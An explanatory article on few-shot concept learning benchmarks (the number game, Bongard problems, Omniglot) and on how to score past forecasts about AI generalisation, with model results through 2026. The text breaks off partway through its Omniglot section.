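# Few-shot concept learning challenges and what their fate says about forecasting AI generalisation

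## What the challenges test and how a forecast about them is scored

Few-shot concept learning means learning a new category or rule from one or a few examples and applying it to new cases, as when a child who has seen two zebras recognises a third. Since the 1960s researchers have built tests of this ability, often choosing tasks that people found easy and the machines of the day failed. Much of the debate has been about four families of tests: Bongard problems (find the rule that separates two sets of drawings), Omniglot (recognise or redraw an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once), tests of systematic compositionality (understand new combinations of known words) and the ARC series (work out how one coloured grid turns into another). Several came with the claim that the machines' failure exposed something missing from deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current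 AI. Such a claim is partly a forecast, which later readers can check.

### A puzzle with four examples

A computer program takes a whole number from 1 to 100 and outputs yes or no according to some simple rule. It outputs yes for 16, 8, 2 and 64. Which other numbers get a yes?

Most people settle on the powers of two, so they accept 4 and 32 and reject 10. The puzzle comes from Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, in which eight people rated how likely each of 30 other numbers was to belong. Almost all their ratings fell near 0 or 1. After seeing only the number 16, the same people had been much less certain, rating 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. When given 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they accepted nearby numbers but lost confidence two or three steps below 16 or above 23.

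The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit "powers of two", but they also fit "even numbers" and "powers of two except 4 and 32". Tenenbaum explains the choice of "powers of two" partly by a preference for small concepts. If the examples are drawn at random from a concept with *h* members, the probability of drawing any particular *n* examples is 1/*h*ⁿ. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour it by about 4,800 to 1, which is why the answer soon seems obvious.

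Used alone, though, that arithmetic can favour implausible concepts. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has only four members, so it beats "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. People never consider it, because they already have a sense of which concepts are plausible. Tenenbaum supplied this sense by hand, listing 5,083 candidate concepts (such as squares, multiples and intervals) and giving each a starting probability. The resulting model matched people's ratings closely, with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

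With so few examples, a system has to rely mostly on background knowledge to learn a concept. Much of the dispute over deep learning is about whether it can acquire that knowledge from data or people have to build it in.

### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives from the previous layer, then passes the results on. To train a network, a computer feeds it examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this very many times. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers. The examples used for training are the training set. Researchers keep other examples back as a test set, because a network can do well on its training set just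 by memorising it.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, usually on a vast amount of writing. A vision-language model also takes in images. For these models, "few-shot learning" often refers more narrowly to answering a new case from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights.

Generalisation means performing correctly on cases that differ from those in training, and how far they differ matters a great deal. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) discusses a set of 20,910 toy commands, such as "run twice and jump", each paired with a sequence of actions. If a researcher holds back 98% of the training commands at random, every test command without an "and" still appears in training about eight times on average, so training covers nearly all the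 pieces in nearly all their positions. If "jump" instead appears only on its own in training and the network is then tested on "run twice and jump", that test case is out-of-distribution, meaning that it was selected by a different rule from the training cases. The term is harder to apply to a language model trained on much of the web, because few people outside the developer know what the training set contained.

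### Three strengths of "deep learning cannot do this"

People who say that deep learning cannot pass some test may mean any of these:

- Today's systems, trained in the usual way, fail it. This is a present-failure claim.
- More data and larger models of the same kind will not pass it. This is a method claim.
- No neural network will pass it without built-in symbolic structure (explicit rules and variables, as in a programming language) or causal structure (an explicit model of what produces what). This is an in-principle claim.

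In an invented example, people solve 92% of 500 puzzles like the one about powers of two, while a network trained on a million other number puzzles solves 24%. If the test was fair, the present-failure claim is true.

The method claim is still open because it concerns a trend, and 24% is a single data point. If a network a tenth of the size scored 23%, increasing the size barely helps, which supports the claim. A score of 6% for the smaller network would cast doubt on it. The in-principle claim is even further from settled, because one network's failure is weak evidence about every network anyone might build.

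Suppose that five years later a system solves 93%. The present-failure claim was still true when its author made it. Whether the stronger claims hold depends on how the system did it. A bigger network with the same training would refute both. A program that engineers wrote to search through combinations of hand-made number rules would refute neither, and the in-principle claim may even look prescient. The result is harder to judge if the system is a language model that drafts hundreds of short programs, tries each on the four examples and keeps one that fits. This is program induction, which means finding a short program that reproduces the examples and using it on new cases. It also relies on test-time computation, which is extra reasoning, search or training done on the problem after ordinary training has ended. Whether such a system counts as "the same kind" of model depends on what the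 author meant by the phrase, which many authors never explained.

Claims that neural networks cannot solve a puzzle even in principle must also be consistent with the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) cites the theorem but overstates it by describing the approximation as something a network "learns" given sufficient data. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, let alone from a few examples. It is therefore hard to argue that networks cannot *represent* the solution to a puzzle, and the defensible claim is that they cannot learn it.

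Some narrower limits have been proved. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites work showing that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, cannot solve many sequential problems if it has to answer immediately. If it can write out intermediate steps, each step extends what it can compute. The proof is sound, but anyone who took it as a limit on transformers in general would have made a bad forecast.

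Even a claim that a model fails today can be wrong if the test measures something other than the ability in question. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Passing can mislead too. Vegner and colleagues recall an experiment meant to show that animals grasp "same" and "different", but some animals solved it by responding to how varied the items were.

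### Scoring a dated forecast

A scorable forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is the written rule for deciding whether the event has happened. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why vague forecasts can't be scored with a pundit's claim that a politician "could get elected", which no result can prove wrong. For the invented puzzle set, a scorable forecast might be: "By 31 December 2030 a system will solve at least 85% of the 500 puzzles, according to the organisers' public results page. Probability: 30%."

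The forecast includes a date because without one it could never be proved false. As Pratt and colleagues point out, anyone could reply that the event just hasn't happened yet. It specifies 85% because people would argue over a phrase like "human level". The results page also has to exist on that date. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against questions that depend on a future report from some consultancy "or similar", since nobody knows whether the report will appear.

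The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For single forecasts the sums are short:

- 10% on an event that happens: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
- 90% on an event that happens: (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01
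- 50% on anything: 0.5² = 0.25, whatever the outcome

The score of 0.81 alone does not show that a forecaster is bad, because about one in ten of the events that a good forecaster puts at 10% will happen. Scores become informative over many forecasts.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, squared the errors so that weather forecasters would not be tempted to report something other than what they believed. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives the best (lowest) expected score, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% to sound decisive gives 0.30, and hedging at 50% gives 0.25.

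Always saying 50% is a weak opponent, however, when most events turn out the same way. In Brier's illustration it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 without any ability to tell a wet day from a dry one. (Brier's own figure is 0.42, because the original formula counts the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately.)

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a post from the research group Rethink Priorities, gave a group of machine-learning researchers a score of 0.21 for their forecasts of 32 milestones and called that a fairly good job. By the post's count, ten of the 32 had happened, so someone who had said 31% for every milestone would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew the 31% in advance, so the researchers deserve some credit, but the score alone is weak evidence that they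 could tell which milestones would come first. The scoring also required judgement calls throughout, because the survey had asked when each task would be "feasible" for a well-funded laboratory, and a laboratory may be able to do a task without ever doing it in public.

### Judging claims with no date or probability

Most of what experts have written about few-shot tests is not precise enough to score with the formula. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI more broadly "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a search through decades of long-range predictions that repeatedly found loose wording, no stated confidence and no plan for checking the results. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and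 1988 is hard to score because it did not specify how accurate "reliable" was, whereas a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can easily be marked as about 10 parts per million too high.

Researchers who introduce a test have even less reason to make precise forecasts. They are usually trying to persuade colleagues that a problem deserves work, and a journal referee is unlikely to ask for a percentage. A reader can't supply the percentage afterwards, because different people use "likely" and "possibly" for very different degrees of confidence. A Brier score computed from such words would mostly reflect the reader's guess.

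Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, even one within a philosophical argument. They extract the most reasonable falsifiable version of the statement, without weakening the claims of a favoured author or exaggerating those of an opponent. They rely on what the author wrote at the time and ignore later clarifications. A reader can then check whether events moved in the direction the author expected, whether success came by the predicted method, and whether any system has met the author's own standard of success.

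A forecast can be right in some respects and wrong in others, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 paper shows. Dreyfus wrote that the optimism of AI researchers would fade and that ambiguity in language would defeat their programs. He was right about the direction for a long time, and Armstrong and colleagues call the prediction "astoundingly prescient". But he also suggested that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that intelligent machines would in the long run need "non-digital automata". By 2014 ordinary digital computers had beaten the best humans at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus had identified the difficulties correctly but got both the bound and the method wrong, so marking the whole paper right or wrong would lose most of what it can teach.

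A forecast is scored by the standard of success its author set, whether or not the result favours the author. If the author asked for human-level accuracy from the same number of examples a person gets, a system that needs a thousand times more has not met the standard. Once a system does meet it, the author's claim has failed, even if the author now wants something harder. Some arguments set no standard that behaviour could meet. In his "Chinese room" argument (1980), the philosopher John Searle accepts that a program might answer exactly as a person would but denies that this would make it understand anything, so no test score could count against his argument. Armstrong and colleagues could extract only side predictions from Searle's paper, including that the rule-based AI of the time would not succeed.

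A forecast should also be graded by someone other than the forecaster. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers grade the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. The volunteers judged them true or weakly true 42% of the time, whereas a review that Kurzweil commissioned had found 102 of 108 correct.

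## Bongard problems, 1967 to 2026

A Bongard problem is a set of twelve small black-and-white drawings, six on the left and six on the right. The left six share something that the right six lack, and the solver has to describe the difference in words. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published the original 100 in a 1967 book on pattern recognition, which came out in English in 1970. Others have since brought the total to a few hundred.

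### An easy problem and a hard one

In problem 36, every drawing on both sides contains a triangle and a circle, so their presence can't be the answer. A solver who looks at how the shapes are arranged will find the triangle above the circle in all six drawings on the left and below it in all six on the right.

Problem 19 is harder. Each drawing shows a shape that narrows somewhere to a "neck", which is horizontal in the left-hand drawings and vertical in the right-hand ones. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, use it as an example of a problem that requires solvers to construct a concept they have probably never needed before. They tried it on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 vision-language model, running inside a larger system of their own. GPT-4o answered that the left-hand images contain a curve narrowing into a "neck". This answer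 identifies the right feature but omits its direction, so the rule fits all twelve drawings. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered that the left-hand shapes have roughly balanced left and right sides joined by horizontal segments in the middle. One human rater accepted this and another rejected it.

### Hofstadter's claim about intelligence

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the puzzles famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). As Hodges (2026) recounts in *Bongard Problems*, Hofstadter placed the skill of solving them "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence", if such a thing exists, and sketched a program that might solve them.

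The program would first label each drawing with simple terms such as "line segment" or "curve", then build up to terms such as "circle" or "right angle". Next it would look for relations between shapes, such as one being to the right of another, and for regularities among its descriptions. Most true descriptions of a drawing don't help tell the two sides apart, so the program would also have to select what to examine and what to ignore. If an idea nearly fit, the program would use a network of linked concepts to replace it with a related one, then describe the drawings again.

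Hofstadter wrote that the puzzles were for pattern-recognisers, "whether human or machine", and none of this is a forecast that machines would fail. Later results can test the link to intelligence, meaning whether a system that solves many of these problems uses anything like the process Hofstadter had in mind. Hodges sees loose parallels in modern AI, for instance between the concept network and word embeddings (the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents words). That parallel is loose because embeddings come out of training, whereas Hofstadter sketched the network by hand.

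In a 2022 essay for *The Economist*, Hofstadter reported that GPT-3, an early large language model, answered nonsense questions as if they made sense, and concluded that it had no idea how clueless it was. A year later he told an interviewer that the progress of such systems had shaken some of his core beliefs and frightened him. GPT-3 took only text, so it could not have attempted a Bongard problem in its original visual form.

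### Solvers with a hand-made vocabulary

Harry Foundalis, one of Hofstadter's doctoral students, built a program in this spirit called Phaeaco and described it in a 2006 dissertation. Phaeaco starts from the pixels. Many small routines look for lines, corners and closed shapes, and together they build a description of each drawing. As they work, matching concepts in a long-term network become active and prompt further searches, so finding one triangle makes the program more ready to find another. Phaeaco then compares the descriptions from the two sides and looks for a feature that separates them.

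In work published between 2018 and 2024, Stefan Depeweg, Constantin Rothkopf and Frank Jäkel tried an approach closer to Tenenbaum's model of the number puzzle. Their system uses ordinary image processing to turn each drawing into symbols for its shapes and their properties. It then uses a formal language to combine the symbols into candidate rules, such as (to invent one) "there is a small circle inside a triangle". The system gives each candidate a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the rule fits the twelve drawings. Bongard chose his drawings so that a person could find the rule, whereas the examples in Tenenbaum's arithmetic were random, and Depeweg and colleagues found that it helped to take this into account.

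*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) reports that for 35 of the problems, the rules this system rated most probable agreed reasonably well with Bongard's own solutions. Depeweg and colleagues thought this was far from human performance but considerably better than earlier programs. That would put Phaeaco, one of those programs, well short of 35.

Both designs depend on concepts that a programmer thought of in advance. A system with no symbol for "neck" cannot state the rule in problem 19 unless it can build that concept from the symbols it has. Langenfeld and colleagues argue more generally that preprocessing the images helps a program only a little, because the relevant features vary so much from problem to problem. These results give only modest support to the idea that built-in symbols were what programs lacked.

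### From stating the rule to sorting pictures

A hundred problems are far too few to train a neural network from scratch, and most image-recognition networks of the 2010s produced a category label, not a sentence. Researchers got round both difficulties by making new problems in bulk and changing the question. The system sees labelled pictures from each side, then receives a new picture and decides which side it belongs to. Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *RuleForge*, compare the main collections:

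| Collection | Pictures | Problems | The solver's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard's originals (1967) | Line drawings | 100 | State the rule |
| Bongard-LOGO (2020) | Computer-generated drawings | 12,000 | Sort a new picture |
| Bongard-HOI (2022) | Photographs of people interacting with objects | about 53,000 | Sort a new picture |
| Bongard-OpenWorld (2024) | Photographs from the web | 1,010 | Sort a new picture |

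The new format let a computer mark the answers and avoided arguments over wording. But a system that guesses is right half the time. A system can also sort a picture correctly without finding the rule, if the picture looks more like those on one side. The animals in Vegner and colleagues' "same or different" example passed in a similar way.

Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the same models on both questions, using 100 problems from Bongard-OpenWorld, and found a very large difference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted new pictures with 96% accuracy. Gemini got only 13 out of 100 and Claude 10 when they had to look at the whole problem and state the rule. Their scores rose to 32 and 53 when they first described each picture separately and then worked from the descriptions. The highest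 score for any model was 57. If someone had forecast in 2020 that a machine would "solve Bongard-OpenWorld-style problems" by the end of 2024, the forecast would have been right or wrong depending on which of the two questions the judge had in mind.

*Playing ZendoWorld*, a 2026 study, found the same separation in a game where the player learns a hidden rule by proposing arrangements of coloured blocks and predicting whether each one fits. A player wins only if their final rule is logically equivalent to the hidden one. One AI system was right in 81% of its predictions but won 16% of its games. People were right in 54% of theirs but won 73% of their games, on a smaller selection of games. Part of the reason may be that a good player tries arrangements whose results are hard to predict, and so often predicts wrongly, which would make prediction accuracy a poor measure of how well someone is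 playing.

Newer models have not closed the gap on every test. Xu and colleagues generated 108,797 new problems in Bongard's format and tested GPT-6-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, on some of them. It picked the right rule from a list 69% of the time but stated it correctly only 21% of the time. On problems that combined two rules in new ways, the figures were 84% and 5%. A small language model marked the answers by comparing them with the intended rule, and it agreed with human markers on 94% of a sample of 400. But an answer that separated the pictures by a rule the designers hadn't thought of would presumably still be marked wrong.

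Training on this kind of problem helps only to a limited extent. Xu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on their problems. It then correctly stated 38% of the rules that had appeared in its training, but under 2% of new combinations of rules, even though its training had included the component rules.

Collections of web photographs also lose images over time. When Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to use Bongard-OpenWorld's 200 test problems in *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought*, only 44 still had all their images available.

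### Vision-language models on the original hundred

Once models could process images and reply in sentences, researchers could return to Bongard's own question. Wüst and colleagues gave each model a single image of all twelve drawings, explained the layout, and asked it to reason step by step before stating one rule for each side. Each model had three attempts at every problem, and a language model compared the answers with the published solutions.

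In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, GPT-4o did best, solving an average of 21 problems out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14 and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 5. In a later version, GPT-4o solved 25 and OpenAI's o1 led with 43. o1 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so some of its advantage probably comes from test-time computation, but it was also trained differently from GPT-4o, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

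Wüst and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test. With ten pairs of rules to choose from, o1 got 91 of the 100 problems right, far more than the 10 expected from blind guessing. But this score is a poor measure of how many problems o1 understood, because a solver can eliminate options without working out what the drawings have in common. If a problem contains no circles, for example, it can rule out every option about circles. An experiment in the first version of the paper fits this explanation. GPT-4o scored 68 with ten options but only 23 when it had to choose among all 100 pairs of rules, barely more than the 21 it scored with no options.

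In one of two further experiments on where the models went wrong, the researchers told the model the correct rule and asked which side's description applied to each drawing. The best model, Gemini 2.0, classified every drawing correctly in only 30 problems, though applying a rule should be easier than finding one. The models that were strongest at finding rules were often worse at applying them. On problem 16, which depends on whether a spiral runs clockwise or anticlockwise, GPT-4o and Claude gave nearly the same answer for every drawing. Problem 55 depends on which side of a notch a small circle is on, but the answers tended to follow whether the circle was in the left or right half of the picture.

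In the other experiment, the models could propose a set of possible rules, and the researchers checked whether the right one was among them. o1 proposed the correct rule for 72 problems, compared with 44 that it solved in at least two of its three attempts at the open question. (The 43 is its average over the attempts.) So it could often produce the right rule without choosing it as its answer.

These results make it less likely that o1 reached its score the way Hofstadter imagined, by forming an idea, checking it against the drawings and changing the idea or the description when they didn't match. o1 passed all three tests on only 14 of the 44 problems it solved. Wüst and colleagues suggest that models may infer a likely rule from an overall impression of the drawings without applying it to each one. People sometimes do that too, but the study didn't give them the same three tests, so it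 doesn't show how unusual o1 is in this respect.

To test whether the models were just unused to line drawings, Małkiński and colleagues rebuilt 60 problems with photographs that express the same kinds of abstract rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 13 of the 60 (22%), about the same rate as the best models achieved on the drawings. Thirty people solved 39 on average, and the lowest scorer solved 23, roughly as many as all the models and methods put together. Bongard-OpenWorld also used photographs, but it had been easier because its rules were easier. A model can recognise someone swinging a tennis racket by relying on the kind of thing captions usually mention, but that doesn't help it distinguish "convex" from "not convex".

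### Two figures for human performance

The first version of *Bongard in Wonderland* reports a human success rate of 84%. In the later version's human study, participants solved an average of about 47 out of 99 problems. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The 84% comes from an experiment by Depeweg and colleagues, who gave 13 people 45 minutes to work on the first 50 problems. Wüst and colleagues averaged the results for 31 of those problems. For the later version, they ran their own study, in which 20 people attempted problems 2 to 100. The best participant solved 68. Langenfeld and colleagues report this study's average of 47 and put the top five at about 63.

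Bongard arranged his problems to get harder and meant people to work through them in order. That accounts for some of the difference but probably not all of it. If people solved 84% of problems 2 to 50, or about 41, an average total of 47 would leave only six successes among the last 50 problems. Yet nearly every problem was solved by at least one participant, and the top five must have solved a good many of the later ones. More likely the 31 problems were also easier than the rest of the first 50, or the second group of people was less skilled or less patient, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

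The comparison in the first version was fair within its limits, because Wüst and colleagues scored the models on the same 31 problems on which people averaged 84%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% of them and GPT-4o 18%. The Debrief's *AI's Puzzle-Solving Limitations* omitted that denominator. It reported that the models had attempted 100 problems, that people averaged 84% and that the best model, GPT-4o, managed 17%. Both percentages refer to the 31 problems, and the best model on those was Claude.

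o1 solved 43 of the 100 problems, which is far below 84% but only about four problems below the later human average of 47. Wüst and colleagues still concluded, with some justification, that models do significantly worse than people. Their best participant solved 25 more problems than o1, and on spatial problems no model reached 25% while the top participants passed 60%. But o1 beat the average participant on problems about geometrical concepts such as convexity, by about 77% to 54%. Overall, o1 was much worse than the best solvers but only slightly worse than the average participant. For a forecast about the whole set, 47 is a better baseline than 84% because it covers nearly all the problems.

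### Rules checked by programs

Langenfeld and colleagues passed that average in February 2026 with a two-step system that combines a vision-language model with program induction.

- A model proposes twelve possible rules for a problem. As a guide to the style of answer, it sees the solutions to a few other problems, including the three just before.
- The system tests each rule. The model writes short Python programs that are supposed to sort the drawings according to the rule, and the system keeps those that get at least 90% of the example drawings right. If no program does, the model sorts the drawings by reasoning in words instead.

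Some rules need a threshold that is hard to guess. Problem 11 separates elongated shapes from compact ones. A program can easily measure how close a shape is to a circle, but it also needs a cutoff between the two groups. The model supplies a plausible range, and an optimisation routine tries 15 values to find the one that best separates the examples.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 of the 99 problems without this machinery and 51 with it. GPT-4o improved from 24 to 31. Two people marked every answer, and a problem counted as solved only if both accepted the answer.

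The symbolic programs may not account for all seven extra problems, because the system also had other advantages, including several candidate rules and a look at neighbouring solutions. A separate test, in which the system already knew the rule and only had to sort held-out drawings, better isolates the programs' effect. Claude got 83.5% right by reasoning in words, 82.1% with programs alone and 86.5% with both. Programs did better on spatial problems, and words on conceptual ones. The programs therefore helped somewhat, but they lend little support to the claim that networks need built-in symbolic structure, since the network wrote the programs itself and was already within three problems of the human average without them.

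Some failures looked like trouble combining ideas that the system could handle separately. In problem 75, a triangle sits on the concave side of an arc. Models did at least as well as people on earlier problems about triangles and about concavity, but the system never proposed the right rule for this one, which people generally solved.

The solutions to Bongard's problems have been on the web for years, and Wüst and colleagues used a public web page as their answer key. They acknowledge that the problems might be in the models' training data. To test for memorisation, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides, so that positive examples became negative ones. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 83.5% to 83.8% for Claude and from 77.5% to 77.1% for GPT-4o.

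The swap is only limited evidence against memorisation, because the researchers ran it only on the sorting task, where the model is given the rule. It shows that the models had not simply learned which drawings belong on the left. It cannot show whether a model that states "triangles against quadrilaterals" worked that out from the drawings or remembered it from a web page, because a model that remembers the solution can state it either way round. Langenfeld and colleagues conclude only that memorisation does not fully explain the results. The low early scores are also some evidence against memorisation. GPT-4o usually failed problem 7, which separates tall shapes from wide ones, and a model that had memorised the answer key would not have.

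### Scores since o1

The project page for *Bongard in Wonderland* adds results for two later OpenAI models, o3, which solved 53 of the 100 problems, and GPT-5, which solved 64. Even allowing for the one problem the human participants skipped, GPT-5 scored far above their average of 47 and about level with the top five, though below the best participant. It also scored well above the 51 that Langenfeld and colleagues reached with synthesised programs. The best model score tripled from 21 in October 2024 to 64 within three generations of models.

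Wüst and colleagues correctly described the failures of the models they tested, subject to the choice of human baseline. Małkiński and colleagues also wrote that "scaling alone may be insufficient" for strong abstract reasoning, partly because small commercial models kept beating the largest open ones, and called for dedicated efforts to improve it. GPT-5's score doesn't settle this hedged claim about methods. Unlike GPT-4o, the models o1, o3 and GPT-5 were trained to reason at length, and a defender of the claim could reasonably count that training as a dedicated effort. But someone who had read "scaling" to include anything a large AI company was likely to do next would have been badly surprised by the later scores. Małkiński and colleagues also expected that better models might eventually overcome the limitations, and scores have since moved in that direction.

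They also predicted that models would in time do better by looking at the whole problem at once than by describing each picture separately. GPT-5's score of 64 is much higher than any 2024 model's score with either method, but judging the prediction would require comparing the two methods on the same newer model.

There are no published results on the original 100 problems for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5's score of 64 may therefore not be the current limit, and some of the remaining 36 problems may already have been solved.

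Results on related tests give only a rough idea of how models would score on Bongard's drawings. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) gave models one picture that shows a new concept and a few that don't, then asked them to sort further pictures. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 90% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra 89%, where guessing would give 50%. But the models were given a hint that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern, and it helped them substantially. Working out what kind of property to look for is a large part of solving Bongard's problems. GPT-6-Sol scored 21% in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where it had to state rules without options to choose from. But those problems were computer-generated and the answers were marked differently, so this result does not convert into a score on Bongard's drawings either.

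## The Omniglot challenge, 2015 to 2026

The Omniglot challenge tests the ability to see one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet, then recognise it in someone else's handwriting or draw it again. This seems a humbler skill than solving a Bongard problem, which requires a person to put a rule into words. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced the challenge's five tasks and a program that did about as well as people on most of them. The program works on the same principle as the model of the number puzzle, which Tenenbaum also built.

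### The characters and the five tasks

Lake and colleagues took 1,623 printed characters from 50 alphabets on omniglot.com, an online encyclopedia of writing systems. The alphabets include Greek, Hebrew and Korean as well as scripts invented for television shows and video games. Twenty online workers copied each character with a mouse or trackpad. The software also recorded their movements as they drew, so every image comes with its strokes in order.

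A system may study 30 of the alphabets (964 characters) beforehand. The other 20 are for testing, on five tasks:

- **Classification:** see one image of a new character and find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. A guesser is wrong 95% of the time.
- **Parsing:** work out which strokes make up a new character, and in what order.
- **New examples:** see one image of a new character and draw it as another person might.
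- **New characters for an alphabet:** see ten characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and invent one that could belong to it.
- **New characters from nothing:** invent a plausible character with no alphabet to match.

In their progress report *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) stated the goal as a single model that performs all five tasks at a human level.

### How Bayesian program learning works

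The 2015 program, Bayesian program learning (BPL), represents each character as a short program for drawing it. BPL can make up a character as follows:

1. Choose how many strokes the character has and how many simple movements make up each stroke.
2. Choose each movement from a library of 1,250, with probabilities that depend on the movement before it.
3. Choose where each stroke begins. Half of all strokes begin somewhere along an earlier stroke, 34% begin independently, 11% begin at the end of an earlier stroke and 5% at its start.
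4. Draw the character with small random changes to its shape, size and position, and turn the path of the pen into inked pixels.

A "T", for example, could be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that begins halfway along it. The random changes in the drawing step account for differences in handwriting. Lake and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the 30 background alphabets, and made the library by sorting about 55,000 recorded movements into groups. The probability of a character, a particular drawing of it and the resulting image is then:

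P(character, drawing, image) = P(character) × P(drawing | character) × P(image | drawing)

where the bar means "given".

To learn a character from one image, BPL works backwards from the pixels to a program that could have produced them. It thins the lines to a width of one pixel and traces them with a virtual pen along up to 150 random routes, favouring smooth continuations. Lifting the pen counts against a route as much as a 45-degree turn, and going back over a line counts as much as a 90-degree turn. BPL breaks the routes into movements, uses the probabilities above to pick the five best programs, and adjusts those to fit the image more closely.

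In the classification task, BPL does this for each of the 20 candidate characters. It then uses each candidate's five programs to try to reproduce the test image, varying only what differs between people's handwriting. Each candidate's score is the log probability that its programs would produce the test image, so a score nearer to zero is better. In one example from the paper, the matching image scores −646 and two others score −1,276 and −1,794. BPL also makes the comparison in reverse, fitting programs for the test image to each candidate, and picks the candidate with the best combined score.

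Unlike Tenenbaum's number model, BPL learns most of its probabilities from data. But its designers built in the facts that characters consist of strokes, that strokes attach to each other in a few standard ways, and that a moving pen leaves ink.

### People, BPL and neural networks in 2015

Lake and colleagues found that people had an error rate of 4.5% on the classification task, while BPL had an error rate of 3.3%. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition at the time, had an error rate of 13.5%. The best neural network, a "siamese" network that another team had designed for this task, had an error rate of 8.0%.

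BPL's lead over people is too small to mean much. Forty people doing ten trials each made about 18 errors in total, and BPL made about 13 in 400 trials. The people also had no incentive to be accurate, as Lake and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. BPL's lead over the networks is more convincing, and it grew when the systems were trained beforehand on only five alphabets, with error rates of about 4% for BPL and 23% for the convolutional network.

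To find out why BPL did well, the researchers disabled parts of it. The error rate was 14.0% for a version limited to drawing each character as one continuous stroke, and 11.0% for a version that greatly overestimated the variation between drawings. But a version with no bias toward familiar strokes had an error rate of 3.5%, so this part of its background knowledge hardly mattered for recognition.

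For the other four tasks, Lake and colleagues used "visual Turing tests". Judges saw work by people next to work by a program and had to pick out the program's. If they were right 50% of the time, they couldn't tell the two apart.

| Task | What the judge compared | Judges' accuracy against BPL | Judges reliably above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | Two grids of nine drawings | 52% | 3 of 48 |
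| Parsing | Two films of a character being drawn | 59% | 6 of 30 |
| New characters for an alphabet | Two grids of four characters | 49% | 8 of 35 |
| New characters from nothing | Two grids of characters | 51% | 2 of 25 |

These tests were not trivial to pass. When the researchers disabled parts of BPL, judges told its drawings from human ones on up to 80% of trials in the new-examples task. The researchers also redrew human and machine strokes with the same digital ink, so judges couldn't rely on line texture.

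The 49% for new alphabet characters is less impressive than it looks. Besides the eight judges who were reliably right, ten were reliably wrong. Those ten could apparently see a difference between the human and machine characters but had it backwards, so about half the judges could tell the two apart. In a control, the researchers assigned BPL's characters to the wrong alphabets, and judges were again right 49% of the time. The test therefore did not measure whether BPL had captured an alphabet's style, although Lake and colleagues report that it did so about as well as people in a separate experiment. People also had only three seconds to draw each invented character, a limit meant to prevent elaborate designs that would have given them away.

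In the parsing task, the judges as a group did reliably better than chance. So even BPL, the only one of these systems to try all five tasks in 2015, fell a little short of human level on one of them.

### The ingredients BPL's authors thought necessary

Lake and colleagues credited BPL's success to three principles, which they predicted would be "critical" in closing the gap between machines and people:

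- **Compositionality:** building a concept out of reusable parts.
- **Causality:** representing the process that produced the examples, here the movement of a pen.
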